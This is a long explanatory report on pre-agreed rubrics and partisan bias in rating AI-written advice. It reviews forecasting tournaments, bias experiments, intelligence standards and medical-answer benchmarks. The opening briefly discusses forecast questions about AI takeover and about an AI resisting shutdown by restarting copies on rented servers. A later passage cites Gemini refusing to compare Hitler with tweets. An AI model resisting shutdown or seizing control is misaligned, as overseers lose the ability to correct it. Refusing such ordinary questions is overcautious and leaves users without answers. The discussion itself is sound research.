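A reader named Ryan objected that the project's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. For example, AI systems could take control from humans but keep many people alive while the economy grew rapidly. Ryan would call this an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost control of its future, but the project's definition would exclude it.

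The institute replied that it had tried a broader definition but could not find a satisfactory way to judge whether it had been met. Its advisers on the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The institute had also asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%. This answers the complaint that everything depended on whether a few people survived, but not Ryan's main point, since a peaceful takeover would not meet that definition either.

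The best shared crux had a similar problem. On another forum, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI could avoid being shut down just by renting servers from several companies and restarting its copies whenever someone deleted one, or whether it would have to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder. Some participants had noticed this problem too. The sceptic James thought a model might only barely meet the criteria, and the concerned participant Wesley said his forecast depended heavily on what counted as resisting shutdown.

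Blake and Yael may therefore have been imagining different events when they answered. If Blake pictured a feeble demonstration and Yael an alarming one, part of their disagreement about what the discovery would imply came from reading the question differently. Evaluators could likewise interpret a rubric differently if it awards full marks for "strong evidence" without an example of evidence that barely qualifies.

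### How well people predict their own reactions

The conditional forecasts served as update statements. Their value depends on whether people can predict their own reactions, and the project gives some reason to doubt that they can.

Participants answered the question about two AI disasters twice, with almost the same wording each time. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if the disasters happened. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, so the disasters now seemed mildly reassuring rather than a warning sign. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

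Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts. Yet within weeks, three of them lowered their forecasts because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI. An update statement written in ten minutes may be little better than a guess. The rent evaluators could write theirs twice, a week apart, and rely only on the figures that stay roughly the same.

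### The questions in late 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030, so it is too early to tell which side is better at predicting AI. One prediction from the 2022 tournament has been settled. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The specialists were closer, but both groups underestimated progress in mathematics, and a single result is weak evidence of their general skill.

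One of the 2023 questions was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. Under the project's rules, a panel decides whether AI supplied the key parts of a solution.

Neither side thought such a solution would reveal much about catastrophe. The median concerned participant put the risk at 20% if AI solved one of these problems and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. These answers can be used to check whether participants react as they said they would. If a sceptic moved to 5% because of such a solution, their 2023 answer would have been a poor guide to what would change their mind.

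Another question was whether an AI system would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters by 2030. The concerned group's median was 33% and the sceptics' 19%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the top human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were still beating individual AI systems in May 2026. They are not the team in the question, but their lead suggests that AI had not yet reached that level.

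### Agreement that leaves the forecasts alone

Opponents can also look for common ground without trying to change each other's forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses humans within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as earlier technologies did. Authors from both sides later published a joint statement that listed points of agreement but did not resolve the differences between their forecasts.

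A government can use a list like this straight away, because it can act on the shared points without deciding who is right about the future. The list is less useful for learning from events, since it doesn't commit either side to changing its mind if a particular thing happens. The institute's project, by contrast, recorded what would change each participant's forecast, but its main purpose was not to find policies that both sides could support.

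Some sceptics might have supported the same policies anyway. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity, because both chances were "too damn high". Two people with very different forecasts can therefore judge a piece of advice alike, if it is sound under both forecasts.

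## Experiments in which judges fixed their criteria first

A pre-agreed rubric is supposed to work because judges who set their criteria before seeing the options can't choose criteria that favour the one they like. One person can do this alone, so researchers have tested it without bringing opponents together. The results are mostly encouraging, but several of the experiments are weaker than they first appear, and none involved a negotiation.

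### Choosing a method before knowing the results

The experiment closest to the rent evaluators' situation is about child care. *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), a doctoral thesis at the University of Virginia, tested whether committing in advance could stop people from judging research by its conclusion. Participants read about studies that compared day care with care at home. One method assigned children to day care or home care at random. The other, statistical matching, compared children in day care with similar children who stayed at home. Some participants said which method they considered more valid before they learned what the studies had found.

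Participants who had not committed behaved much like Lord and colleagues' students, rejecting the method and findings of a study that challenged their beliefs about child care. Ebersole found that the initial beliefs of those who had committed no longer predicted how they evaluated the evidence. Those participants also revised their beliefs more.

Tierney and colleagues, whose team included Ebersole, reanalysed the data. They write in the text that commitment eliminated the influence of prior beliefs, but in a summary table that it attenuated it. Both words can describe the same result, because failing to detect a correlation does not show that it is zero. Suppose the correlation between belief and rating is 0.30 without commitment and 0.05 among 200 people who committed. The second correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09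 to 0.19, so more than half of the original correlation could remain. "Attenuated" is therefore the safer description, since the experiment supports a reduction but does not establish whether it was complete.

Part of the reduction also follows from the order of events. People who prefer random assignment before learning what either study found can't be choosing it for its result. If they then repeat that answer, their ratings can't favour their own side on average, however biased they would otherwise have been. The change in beliefs is more informative because the design didn't force it. After learning the results, participants who had committed could have kept their old opinion of day care, but they changed it more than the others did.

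Ebersole's other experiments suggest why. Participants attempted a set of difficult anagrams and reported how well they expected to do, either beforehand or in retrospect. Those who reported beforehand gave predictions further from their actual performance than those who reported in retrospect, and they changed their opinion of their own verbal ability more. A follow-up experiment found no sign that they were misremembering their initial opinion.

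This supports using update statements, because a written prediction makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result in the way Kahneman described.

But writing things down can also make people more stubborn. People who write down a first estimate tend to neglect later information that challenges it, because they want to be consistent. The difference may be that a prediction about anagrams is proved right or wrong within minutes, whereas a person can go on defending a first estimate. An update statement includes a current level of confidence, which its author may want to defend, but it also promises a change, which the wish to be consistent should help the author carry out. A provisional score for the memo would give the rent evaluators a position to defend without committing them to any change, so they should avoid writing one down.

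### Beliefs and wishes

Ebersole took the child-care materials from an experiment on wishful thinking described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Parents and Science*. Some volunteers in that experiment thought home care was better for children but planned to use day care themselves. They gave higher ratings to whichever study supported day care, and afterwards no longer believed that day care was much worse. Their wishes seemed to influence them more than their prior beliefs did.

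In Ebersole's much larger sample, by contrast, people in the same position favoured the study that agreed with what they already believed, even though it was bad news for them. Parents who had made the choice were no different from people who only expected to make it. Tierney and colleagues conclude that beliefs, not wishes, drive the bias, though they planned this comparison after Ebersole had collected the data.

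If they are right, committing to criteria has a drawback. It stops evaluators from irrationally discounting a result because it is unpleasant, but also from discounting one because it conflicts with well-founded beliefs, which can be rational under Bayes' rule. For example, if a memo cites a city in which a cap doubled the number of new flats, an opponent of caps has good reason to suspect an error in the data. This is another reason to let evaluators write objections beside their final marks.

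### Rating the method blind

Psychologists have long struggled to distinguish biased judgements from sceptical ones, because both can produce the same ratings. Celniker (2022) tried to separate them in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*. In four pre-registered experiments with 4,010 people, participants were randomly assigned to judge the quality of a study's methods either before or after learning its results. The ratings made beforehand provide a baseline for how people with similar politics judge the same methods when the results can't influence them.

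In all four experiments, people who knew the results relied on their prior beliefs more than the baseline group did. Most of the difference came from marking down unwelcome studies, and much less from marking up welcome ones. Judging the methods blind also affected how credible people later found unwelcome results and how they revised their beliefs. Feelings and expectations were hard to separate, but Celniker found that each had its own effect, unlike in the reanalysis of Ebersole's data.

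A baseline would also help the council tell which camp is responsible for the agreement gap, which the gap alone can't show. Suppose a memo recommends a rent cap, and supporters and opponents of caps both give its method 6.8 on average when they can't see the recommendation. Once they can see it, supporters give the method 7 and opponents 4.8. The gap is 2.2 points, and the opponents account for 2.0 of them. If the memo recommended against a cap, supporters would probably be the ones who lowered their ratings.

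Celniker concludes that partisans are biased and that purely rational accounts of their ratings fail. This seems mostly right, although a rational reader might lower a rating a little after seeing a surprising result, as in the Bayesian example about the death penalty. This justification weakens as the study is described more fully. It also doesn't apply to narrow questions about the method, such as whether the sample was large enough.

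Hiding the recommendation of a policy memo is harder than hiding the results of a study, because the reasoning usually reveals it. The council could instead ask the AI system first for a plan that names the cities it would compare, the years it would cover and the data it would use. Both evaluators would rate the plan before the system wrote the memo. An experienced evaluator might still guess the recommendation from the choice of cities, but a guess should affect the rating less than reading the recommendation in the memo's first paragraph.

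### Men, women and the job of police chief

Hiring resembles rating a memo more than committing to one of two research methods does, because an applicant has several qualities and somebody has to decide how much each one matters. In experiments published in 2005 by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people considering applicants for police chief did not see a man as tougher or better educated than a woman with the same description, but they changed their view of what the job required. If the man was the tough one, they thought a police chief needed toughness, and if he had other strengths, they gave those more weight. They could favour the man without misjudging anyone's abilities, just as the two rent evaluators could give the memo an 8 and a 4 without disagreeing about any sentence in it.

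If shifting criteria cause the discrimination, fixing them early should stop it. In Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment, which had 117 participants, some people committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender and others did not. These are the average ratings that male participants gave:

| Male participants | Male applicant | Female applicant | Advantage of the man |
|---|---|---|---|
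| Had not committed to criteria | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
| Had committed to criteria | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

Committing to criteria first lowered the man's rating by about a point and raised the woman's by about 0.8, which removed his advantage and left her slightly ahead. The gap between them shifted by 1.77 points in total, a large effect for an intervention that takes so little effort.

But this result comes from few people. If the 117 participants were split evenly between men and women, between the two applicants and between the two conditions, each figure in the table is the average of about 15 ratings. If the ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 3.3 points. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that commitment helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

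Tierney and colleagues, who included Uhlmann, returned to this work in 2020 with a far larger sample and found the bias reversed. Men preferred female applicants for police chief by about 0.13 standard deviations, and women had no consistent preference. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 thought men would favour male applicants. The team's preferred explanation is that some participants guessed what the experiment was about and were anxious not to look sexist. Participants who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour women.

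The 2020 team did not test commitment, so their result is not a failed replication of the commitment effect. They combined the first experiment from 2005 with one from a 2007 follow-up and left out the experiment in which people fixed their criteria. The evidence that commitment works in hiring has therefore not changed since 2005, but the explanation of why it works now has less support. In 2020 the applicant's gender had no overall effect on which criteria people considered important. Only participants who thought of themselves as especially objective shifted the criteria, and they shifted them in favour of women.

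In 2007, Uhlmann and Cohen found that prompting people to feel objective made them rely more on sexist beliefs. In 2020, a similar prompt made men rate female applicants more favourably. The effect changed direction along with the underlying preference, so feeling objective may simply make people more willing to act on whatever preference they have. Rubrics could have the same effect, because filling in numbers under agreed headings feels objective. An evaluator who gives a memo 3 for its treatment of construction may trust that score more than a general impression, and check it less.

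### One second-grader's weekend

Ebersole's participants and those in the hiring experiment stated their own standards, but in most organisations raters use a rubric that somebody else wrote. The education researcher David Quinn tested that arrangement with teachers and described the results in *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next, 2021).

Quinn asked 1,549 American teachers to grade a short piece of writing about a boy's weekend, apparently by a second-grader. Every teacher saw the same text except for the name of the boy's brother, which was either Dashawn, suggesting a Black author, or Connor, suggesting a white one. Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what those levels meant. They then rated it again with a four-level rubric that covered only how well the author recounted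 an event.

On the vague scale, about 35% of teachers rated the "Connor" version at grade level or above and about 30% did so for the "Dashawn" version, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. With the rubric, there was almost no difference, and about 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings.

Quinn found that teachers' racial attitudes did not predict who would show the bias, whether measured by a reaction-time test or by a question about how warmly they felt towards each group. However, only 675 teachers produced valid scores on the reaction-time test. The gap was larger than average among white teachers (about 8 points) and women (7 points), but these comparisons were exploratory. A council may likewise struggle to identify biased evaluators by interviewing them.

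The two ratings differed in more than the specific criteria. The experiment may well still be evidence that rubrics reduce bias, which is how it is often cited.

Quinn had every teacher use the rubric second so that its criteria would not affect the rating on the vague scale, and teachers could not go back to change their first answer. Teachers who wanted to be consistent should have carried any bias into the second rating, which would make the rubric's result more impressive. But people may judge a text more fairly the second time they consider it, whatever scale they use. Quinn could have checked this by asking some teachers to use the vague scale twice.

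The scales also had different lengths, but a bias of the same strength should still have been visible on the rubric. With only four levels, a small bias might fail to push a rating from one level to the next. This is less of a problem here because Quinn compared the share of teachers whose ratings were above a cut-off, and that share was similar on both scales. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop from 35% to 30% corresponds to a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations. The same shift on the rubric would have reduced 37% to about 32%.

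The change in what teachers were judging is harder to dismiss. "Grade level" covers spelling, grammar, organisation and anything else a teacher cares about, while the rubric covered one skill. The precise wording may have made teachers fairer, or they may have been biased about spelling and grammar all along, which the rubric left out. In that case, a school using the rubric would have avoided the bias only by no longer assessing whether the boy was writing at grade level. The council would make the same mistake if its rubric covered only points that neither evaluator disputes.

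The numbers are also less precise than they look. If half of the teachers saw each version, a rough calculation gives the 4.7-point gap a margin of error of about 4.7 points either way. The gap on the rubric has a similar margin, so the data are compatible with a remaining bias of 3 or 4 points. The experiment is only moderate evidence that the gap shrank.

Quinn cautions that these teachers didn't know the child, had no time pressure and received no training in the rubric, and that earlier research suggests rubrics do not make grading more consistent unless teachers learn how to use them. The experiment also differs from disputes over AI advice because the bias concerned who had written the text rather than what it said. An evaluator who has opposed rent caps for years has a position to defend, unlike a teacher who imagines Dashawn's brother as the author.

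### A contest between 30 remedies

Fixing criteria is only one way to reduce bias, and a single experiment can't show whether it is better than the alternatives. The psychologist Jordan Axt and colleagues organised a contest to compare 30 interventions collected from researchers. More than 20,000 people chose among applicants in an invented admissions task. People tend to favour physically attractive applicants in such tasks, and each intervention was meant to reduce that tendency.

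Only four of the 30 interventions clearly worked. The most effective ones mostly gave people a concrete strategy for concentrating on the relevant qualifications and ignoring the applicant's appearance, which supports the idea behind a rubric. But some very similar interventions had different effects, so the exact instructions seem to matter in ways no one can yet explain. The 87% failure rate among ideas that researchers considered worth submitting is also a reason to be cautious about any untested remedy, including a pre-agreed rubric.

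The organisers then tried the four successful interventions on a different bias, favouritism based on applicants' political affiliation, and found similar effects. They also found similar effects among people with hiring experience. The political test makes the contest more relevant to the rent evaluators than Quinn's experiment is, since political loyalty is at least related to opinions on policy.

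Axt and colleagues also distinguished between two ways an intervention can help, by reducing favouritism towards one group or by reducing errors of every kind. Suppose people wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants from their own party and 30% from the other. If they became more careful and halved all their errors, they would wrongly reject 10% and 15%. The gap would be half as large, but they would still wrongly reject qualified applicants from the other party 50% more often. Some of the successful interventions worked mainly by reducing errors of every kind.

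A rubric might do the same, just by making evaluators read the whole memo. But greater care reduces errors only where there is a right answer. The organisers of the contest knew which applicants were better qualified because they had invented the applicants. The vacancy rate in a rent memo also has a right answer, so two careful evaluators should give it the same mark. However carefully they read, though, they could still disagree as much as before about how much a tenant's security is worth compared with a new flat.

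### What changes when the criteria are negotiated

In all of these experiments, people chose criteria alone or took them from the researchers. Nobody had to agree on criteria with a person who wanted the opposite answer. Requiring that agreement has disadvantages, but in one respect it should make a rubric more effective than one person's commitment to criteria.

Committing to criteria in advance works best when people can't foresee whom the criteria will help. Ebersole's participants did not know whether the randomised study would favour day care or home care, so choosing a method early gave them no advantage. The rent evaluators know their subject well enough to foresee whom a criterion will help. Before any memo arrives, the opponent of caps can predict that memos in favour of caps will be weak on construction.

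Suppose a typical memo recommending a cap deserves 8 for its treatment of tenants and 4 for its treatment of construction, and a typical memo against a cap deserves 4 for tenants and 8 for construction. Both evaluators agree on those marks. Each evaluator fixes the weights for the two criteria in advance and sticks to them.

| Weights | Memo recommending a cap | Memo recommending against a cap |
|---|---|---|
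| Supporter alone: 80% tenants, 20% construction | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Opponent alone: 20% tenants, 80% construction | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Negotiated: 50% each | 6 | 6 |

When the evaluators commit separately, the agreement gap is 2.4 points for both memos, even though neither evaluator has broken a rule or changed a mark, because their prior opinions had already shaped the weights. Negotiation removes the gap completely in this example, because each evaluator has a reason to resist weights that favour the other. An experiment in which individuals commit alone could miss this benefit entirely.

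Getting people to keep to criteria they negotiated is harder. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants only had to stick to their own opinion of what a police chief needs, which most people like to do. An opponent who accepted a weight of 50% for tenants as a concession still thinks it should be 20%. They can get their preferred total of 4.8 for the memo recommending a cap by lowering its mark for tenants from 8 to 5.6. We can't tell from the experiments how often people would do that. They might do it less if they knew the supporter would see every mark and could ask for a reason.

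The delay between setting criteria and applying them could also matter. In an experiment, people usually do both in the same sitting. The rent evaluators might negotiate their criteria in March and read the memo in May, after two months of arguing about rent caps in public.

To test whether negotiation adds anything, researchers could randomly assign evaluators to rate memos on both sides using no criteria, criteria they wrote themselves, a rubric from the researchers, or a rubric they negotiated with an opponent. Without the two middle groups, a smaller agreement gap after negotiation might only mean that any list of criteria is better than none.

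## Shared rubrics for intelligence reports and AI answers

Two people who accept the same rubric may still give a memo different scores. Intelligence agencies and AI developers already use shared rubrics to score advice, and researchers have measured how closely the raters agree. Most of these raters had no known dispute with one another, so the results suggest how much disagreement to expect before opposing opinions add to it.

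### Nine standards for intelligence reports

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. This error and the failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to demand standards for intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, introduced them in 2007. It revised them in 2015 and 2023, according to the government's page on the *IC Analytic Standards*.

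ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) lists nine standards for how analysts should reason and present their conclusions. The right-hand column shows how each could apply to a memo on rent caps.

| Standard | Example in a memo on rent caps |
|---|---|
| 1. Describes the quality of its sources, data and methods | Explains who counted the empty flats, and when |
| 2. Expresses and explains uncertainty | Gives the chance that building will fall, and the reasons for doubt |
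| 3. Separates information from assumptions and judgements | Labels the similarity of two cities as an assumption |
| 4. Analyses alternatives | Considers whether interest rates, and not the cap, reduced building elsewhere |
| 5. Is relevant to its readers and addresses implications | Explains what a cap would do to the council's own housing plans |
| 6. Argues clearly and logically | Puts the main message first and acknowledges contrary evidence |
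| 7. Explains any change from earlier judgements | Notes that last year's memo recommended against a cap |
| 8. Makes accurate judgements | Commits to a clear forecast that someone can check later |
| 9. Uses visual information where appropriate | Charts building permits before and after a cap |

Parts of the directive are specific. For example, "likely" has to mean a probability of 55 to 80%, and "very likely" 80 to 95%. Analysts should also name developments that would change their judgement, which is close to asking them for a crux. Two evaluators could check whether a memo does these things whatever they think of its recommendation.

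The directive also forbids analysts from letting a preference for a particular policy influence their judgement. But this rule is separate from the nine standards, and ODNI's evaluators use a rubric that covers only those nine. A slanted report could therefore score well if it met those standards.

For the eighth standard, which concerns accuracy, raters classify a judgement as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", since nobody knows whether a forecast is accurate until later. A clearly worded forecast can do well on that scale and still turn out to be wrong.

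According to the National Intelligence University (2024), some critics find the standards too elementary to contribute much to good analysis. Many of these critics still agree with the defenders that the standards improve on what came before, because they raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling".

### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested whether different people apply the standards in the same way. They recruited 15 people in Melbourne who had marked essays and who held or were studying for a research degree in the humanities. Over four days, each rater scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used the ODNI's rubric without the standard on changes from earlier judgements, because these reports had no predecessors.

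Unlike Quinn's teachers, these raters had two hours of training, in which they scored sample reports, compared results and agreed on how to interpret the criteria.

Marcoci and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. A value of 1 means the raters agree completely, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

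A single rater's reliability was 0.366, so almost two-thirds of the variation depended on who did the scoring. Reliability rose to 0.498 for the average of two raters, 0.608 for three and 0.897 for all 15. Averaging helps because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out. With 15 raters, the variation from disagreement shrinks to a fifteenth of its size, so reliability is 0.366 / (0.366 + 0.634 / 15), or about 0.90.

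Removing one bad criterion, the standard on visual information, helped almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Three raters reached 0.759 without it, compared with 0.768 for six raters using the full rubric. The council could therefore save a lot of work by testing its rubric on a few old memos and dropping any criterion that evaluators can't apply consistently, unless either side's case depends on it.

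The raters' own complaints help explain the low figure for individuals:

- Some criteria rewarded the presence of a feature, such as a heading that separated facts from assumptions, however badly the report used it.
- The difference between "fair" and "good" was often unclear. One rater did not know what to do with a report that gave more than one sentence of detail but less than a "considerable" amount.
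- A report could score highly without answering the question.
- The rubric did not explain how to combine the criteria, so raters may have applied private weights.

The last complaint matters most for the rent evaluators, since private weights alone could produce their 8 and 4.

The reports were simpler than real ones, which have conflicting sources and gaps in their information. Marcoci and colleagues expect real reports to be harder to assess, although experienced intelligence evaluators might be more consistent than the study's recruits. They recommend at least three raters per report, but the rent memo has only two, who hold different views on its subject.

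### Raters who agree and are wrong together

Averaging more raters' scores makes the result easier to reproduce, but it can't remove an error that all the raters make. Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge that consistent ratings may not capture the true quality of a report's reasoning. They also mention that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers questioned in 2011 whether reports that comply with the standards contain more accurate predictions.

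A shared prior can even make raters look more reliable. Suppose the true quality of memos on rent caps has a variance of 1, and each rater's individual errors have a variance of 1.73. A single rater's reliability is then 1 / (1 + 1.73), or 0.37, about what Marcoci and colleagues found. Half the memos recommend a cap and half oppose one, and the two halves are equally good.

Now suppose all the raters support caps, and each adds a point to every memo in favour and subtracts a point from every memo against. Because they all make the same adjustments, these count in the calculation as real differences between the memos. The variance between memos rises to 2, and reliability to 2 / (2 + 1.73), or 0.54. If half the raters are opponents who do the reverse, the same adjustments count as disagreement, and reliability falls to 1 / (1 + 1.73 + 1), or 0.27.

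| Panel | Reliability of a single rater | Average advantage of memos that recommend a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased raters | 0.37 | 0 points |
| Supporters only | 0.54 | 2 points |
| Half supporters, half opponents | 0.27 | 0 points |

If the council chose the panel with the most consistent scores, it would choose the most biased one. The mixed panel has the least consistent scores, but their average is fair as long as the two sides are equally numerous and equally biased. High reliability is therefore reassuring only if the raters disagree about the conclusion.

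### Physicians who score medical answers

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well AI models answer questions about health. Working with OpenAI, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, so an answer can lose points for dangerous advice as well as gain them for good advice.

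Most of the evidence on agreement comes from a smaller set of 34 "consensus criteria", which OpenAI applied to many conversations. Groups of physicians also classified these conversations by consensus, for instance by whether the user had left out information that the model needed. The physicians may have differed about treatments, but OpenAI did not choose them for opposing views, and nobody asked two opposing camps to agree on criteria.

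Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. In each case, physicians (usually two) had independently decided whether an answer met one of the 34 criteria. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of cases. The physicians' agreement was therefore only about a third of the way from the level expected by chance to complete agreement, even though each decision was a simple yes or no.

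Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, but the physicians could still have been split into opposing camps. Suppose the supporter of rent caps passes 90% of memos in favour and 60% of memos against, while the opponent does the reverse. If the two kinds of memo are equally common, both evaluators pass 75% and look equally strict. Disagreement of this kind among the physicians would be part of the 82% of the variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explained. To find camps, researchers would have to measure the agreement gap.

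Missing information was one of the few things that predicted disagreement. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% when the medical facts themselves were uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Physicians can agree that a good answer should admit when doctors don't know something, but if the user has not mentioned their age, each physician may have a different patient in mind.

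The rent evaluators can prevent some disagreement of this kind by reading the same description of the city, its vacancy rate and the council's goals. The benefit may be small, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria worded to call for a value judgement produced only slightly more disagreement than factual ones.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be random. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal cells that are hard to classify and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the rent evaluators rescored a few memos after a month without seeing their first marks, the council would know how much of their disagreement to expect from chance.

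Raters have agreed more in later medical tests that used detailed rubrics. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians who had not helped write the rubrics each made 1,296 judgements about one model's answers. Their agreement averaged 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when they judged whether the model had applied medical evidence properly, individual physicians scored only 0.48 to 0.69. Few answers met those criteria, so these lower figures are imprecise.

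*ClinConsensus* (2026) had two separate groups of physicians score the same answers to 250 Chinese medical cases. The groups' agreement was substantial but uneven. The difficult answers were often plausible overall but omitted something important, such as when a patient should seek emergency care.

The rent evaluators could likewise agree on whether a memo cites two other cities and still disagree about whether the evidence from those cities applies to their own city.

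### What discussion settled among AI safety researchers

Medical raters can consult established knowledge, but someone judging a research plan has to guess what the research will find, which is closer to judging a policy. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well people and AI models make such judgments about AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5 with a common rubric. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see whether a researcher's preference between two proposals was more than personal opinion, the team compared it with the preferences of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

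Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair about which proposal was better 53% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. The published headline is that agreement rose to 68% with discussion and a filter for strong confidence. The filter seems to have done much of the work:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
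| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Across all levels of confidence, discussion did not increase agreement with outsiders. The rise from 59% to 68% among confident researchers is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so it could easily be due to chance. Two people who talk may also come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with anyone else. If the rent evaluators reach similar scores after a long conversation, the council should check those scores against another pair's.

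For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers matched those preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Because these figures come from pairs in which a researcher saw a clear difference in quality, the 53% is a better guide to how often two experts will agree about an ordinary pair.

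Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. The last column of this table lists a possible remedy for each reason.

| Reason for disagreement | Share | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different beliefs about facts, such as how well a technique will work | 23% | New evidence |
| Different views of a proposal's importance, feasibility or novelty, or of how to combine them | 21% | Agreed weights, for part of it |
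| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Discussion |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Discussion |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | A more precise rubric |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unknown |

Agreeing on weights in advance would have addressed at most 21% of these disagreements. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which people can often sort out without negotiating criteria. The largest single category was different beliefs about the facts, which would have remained under any rubric that didn't settle those facts.

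The shares would probably differ for rent caps. These ten people worked in the same small field, and nobody chose them because they disagreed. Evaluators who have argued about rent caps in public for years would presumably misread each other's evidence less often and disagree more about facts and weights.

### Where Republicans and Democrats agree about slant

People with opposing political views have rated AI answers to political questions. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 AI models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans whether the answers leaned left or right. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the results.

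On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven. The two groups differed more about the size of the slant, which Republicans considered larger. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

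The Democrats' ratings are more informative because they went against their own politics. Suppose there is an even chance that a memo in favour of rent caps is slanted. An opponent of caps calls 90% of slanted memos slanted, but also 50% of balanced ones. A supporter calls 50% of slanted memos slanted, and 10% of balanced ones. If the opponent calls the memo slanted, the chance that it is slanted rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If the supporter does, it rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%.

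In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five main models, and Republicans again saw more of it. Participants in this round also rated the quality of the answers, and their ratings showed an agreement gap. Republicans and Democrats each gave higher marks than the other group did to answers that leaned toward their own party.

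But members of both parties and independents gave their highest marks to answers without a slant, so people seem to want more than agreement with their own side. This result may be partly circular, because the participants judged both slant and quality, and someone who dislikes an answer for another reason may call it slanted.

These ratings also don't show whether an answer is correct. An answer can avoid a slant by drawing no conclusion, even though the facts may favour one side. Hall gives the example of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more.

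Other attempts to measure slant have run into disputes about the labels. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post investigation of six leading models. The investigation found that most took left-leaning positions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* criticises a widely shared test that limited models to 30 words and counted some answers as right-wing that most Republicans would reject. Republicans and Democrats could have settled the labelling problem by agreeing on the labels before the test.

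### The search for a direct test

The studies so far have had either a common rubric or raters with opposing views, but not both. A direct test would need opponents to write the rubric together and then use it to score AI output. A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no such test, though it may have missed one. Two projects come fairly close.

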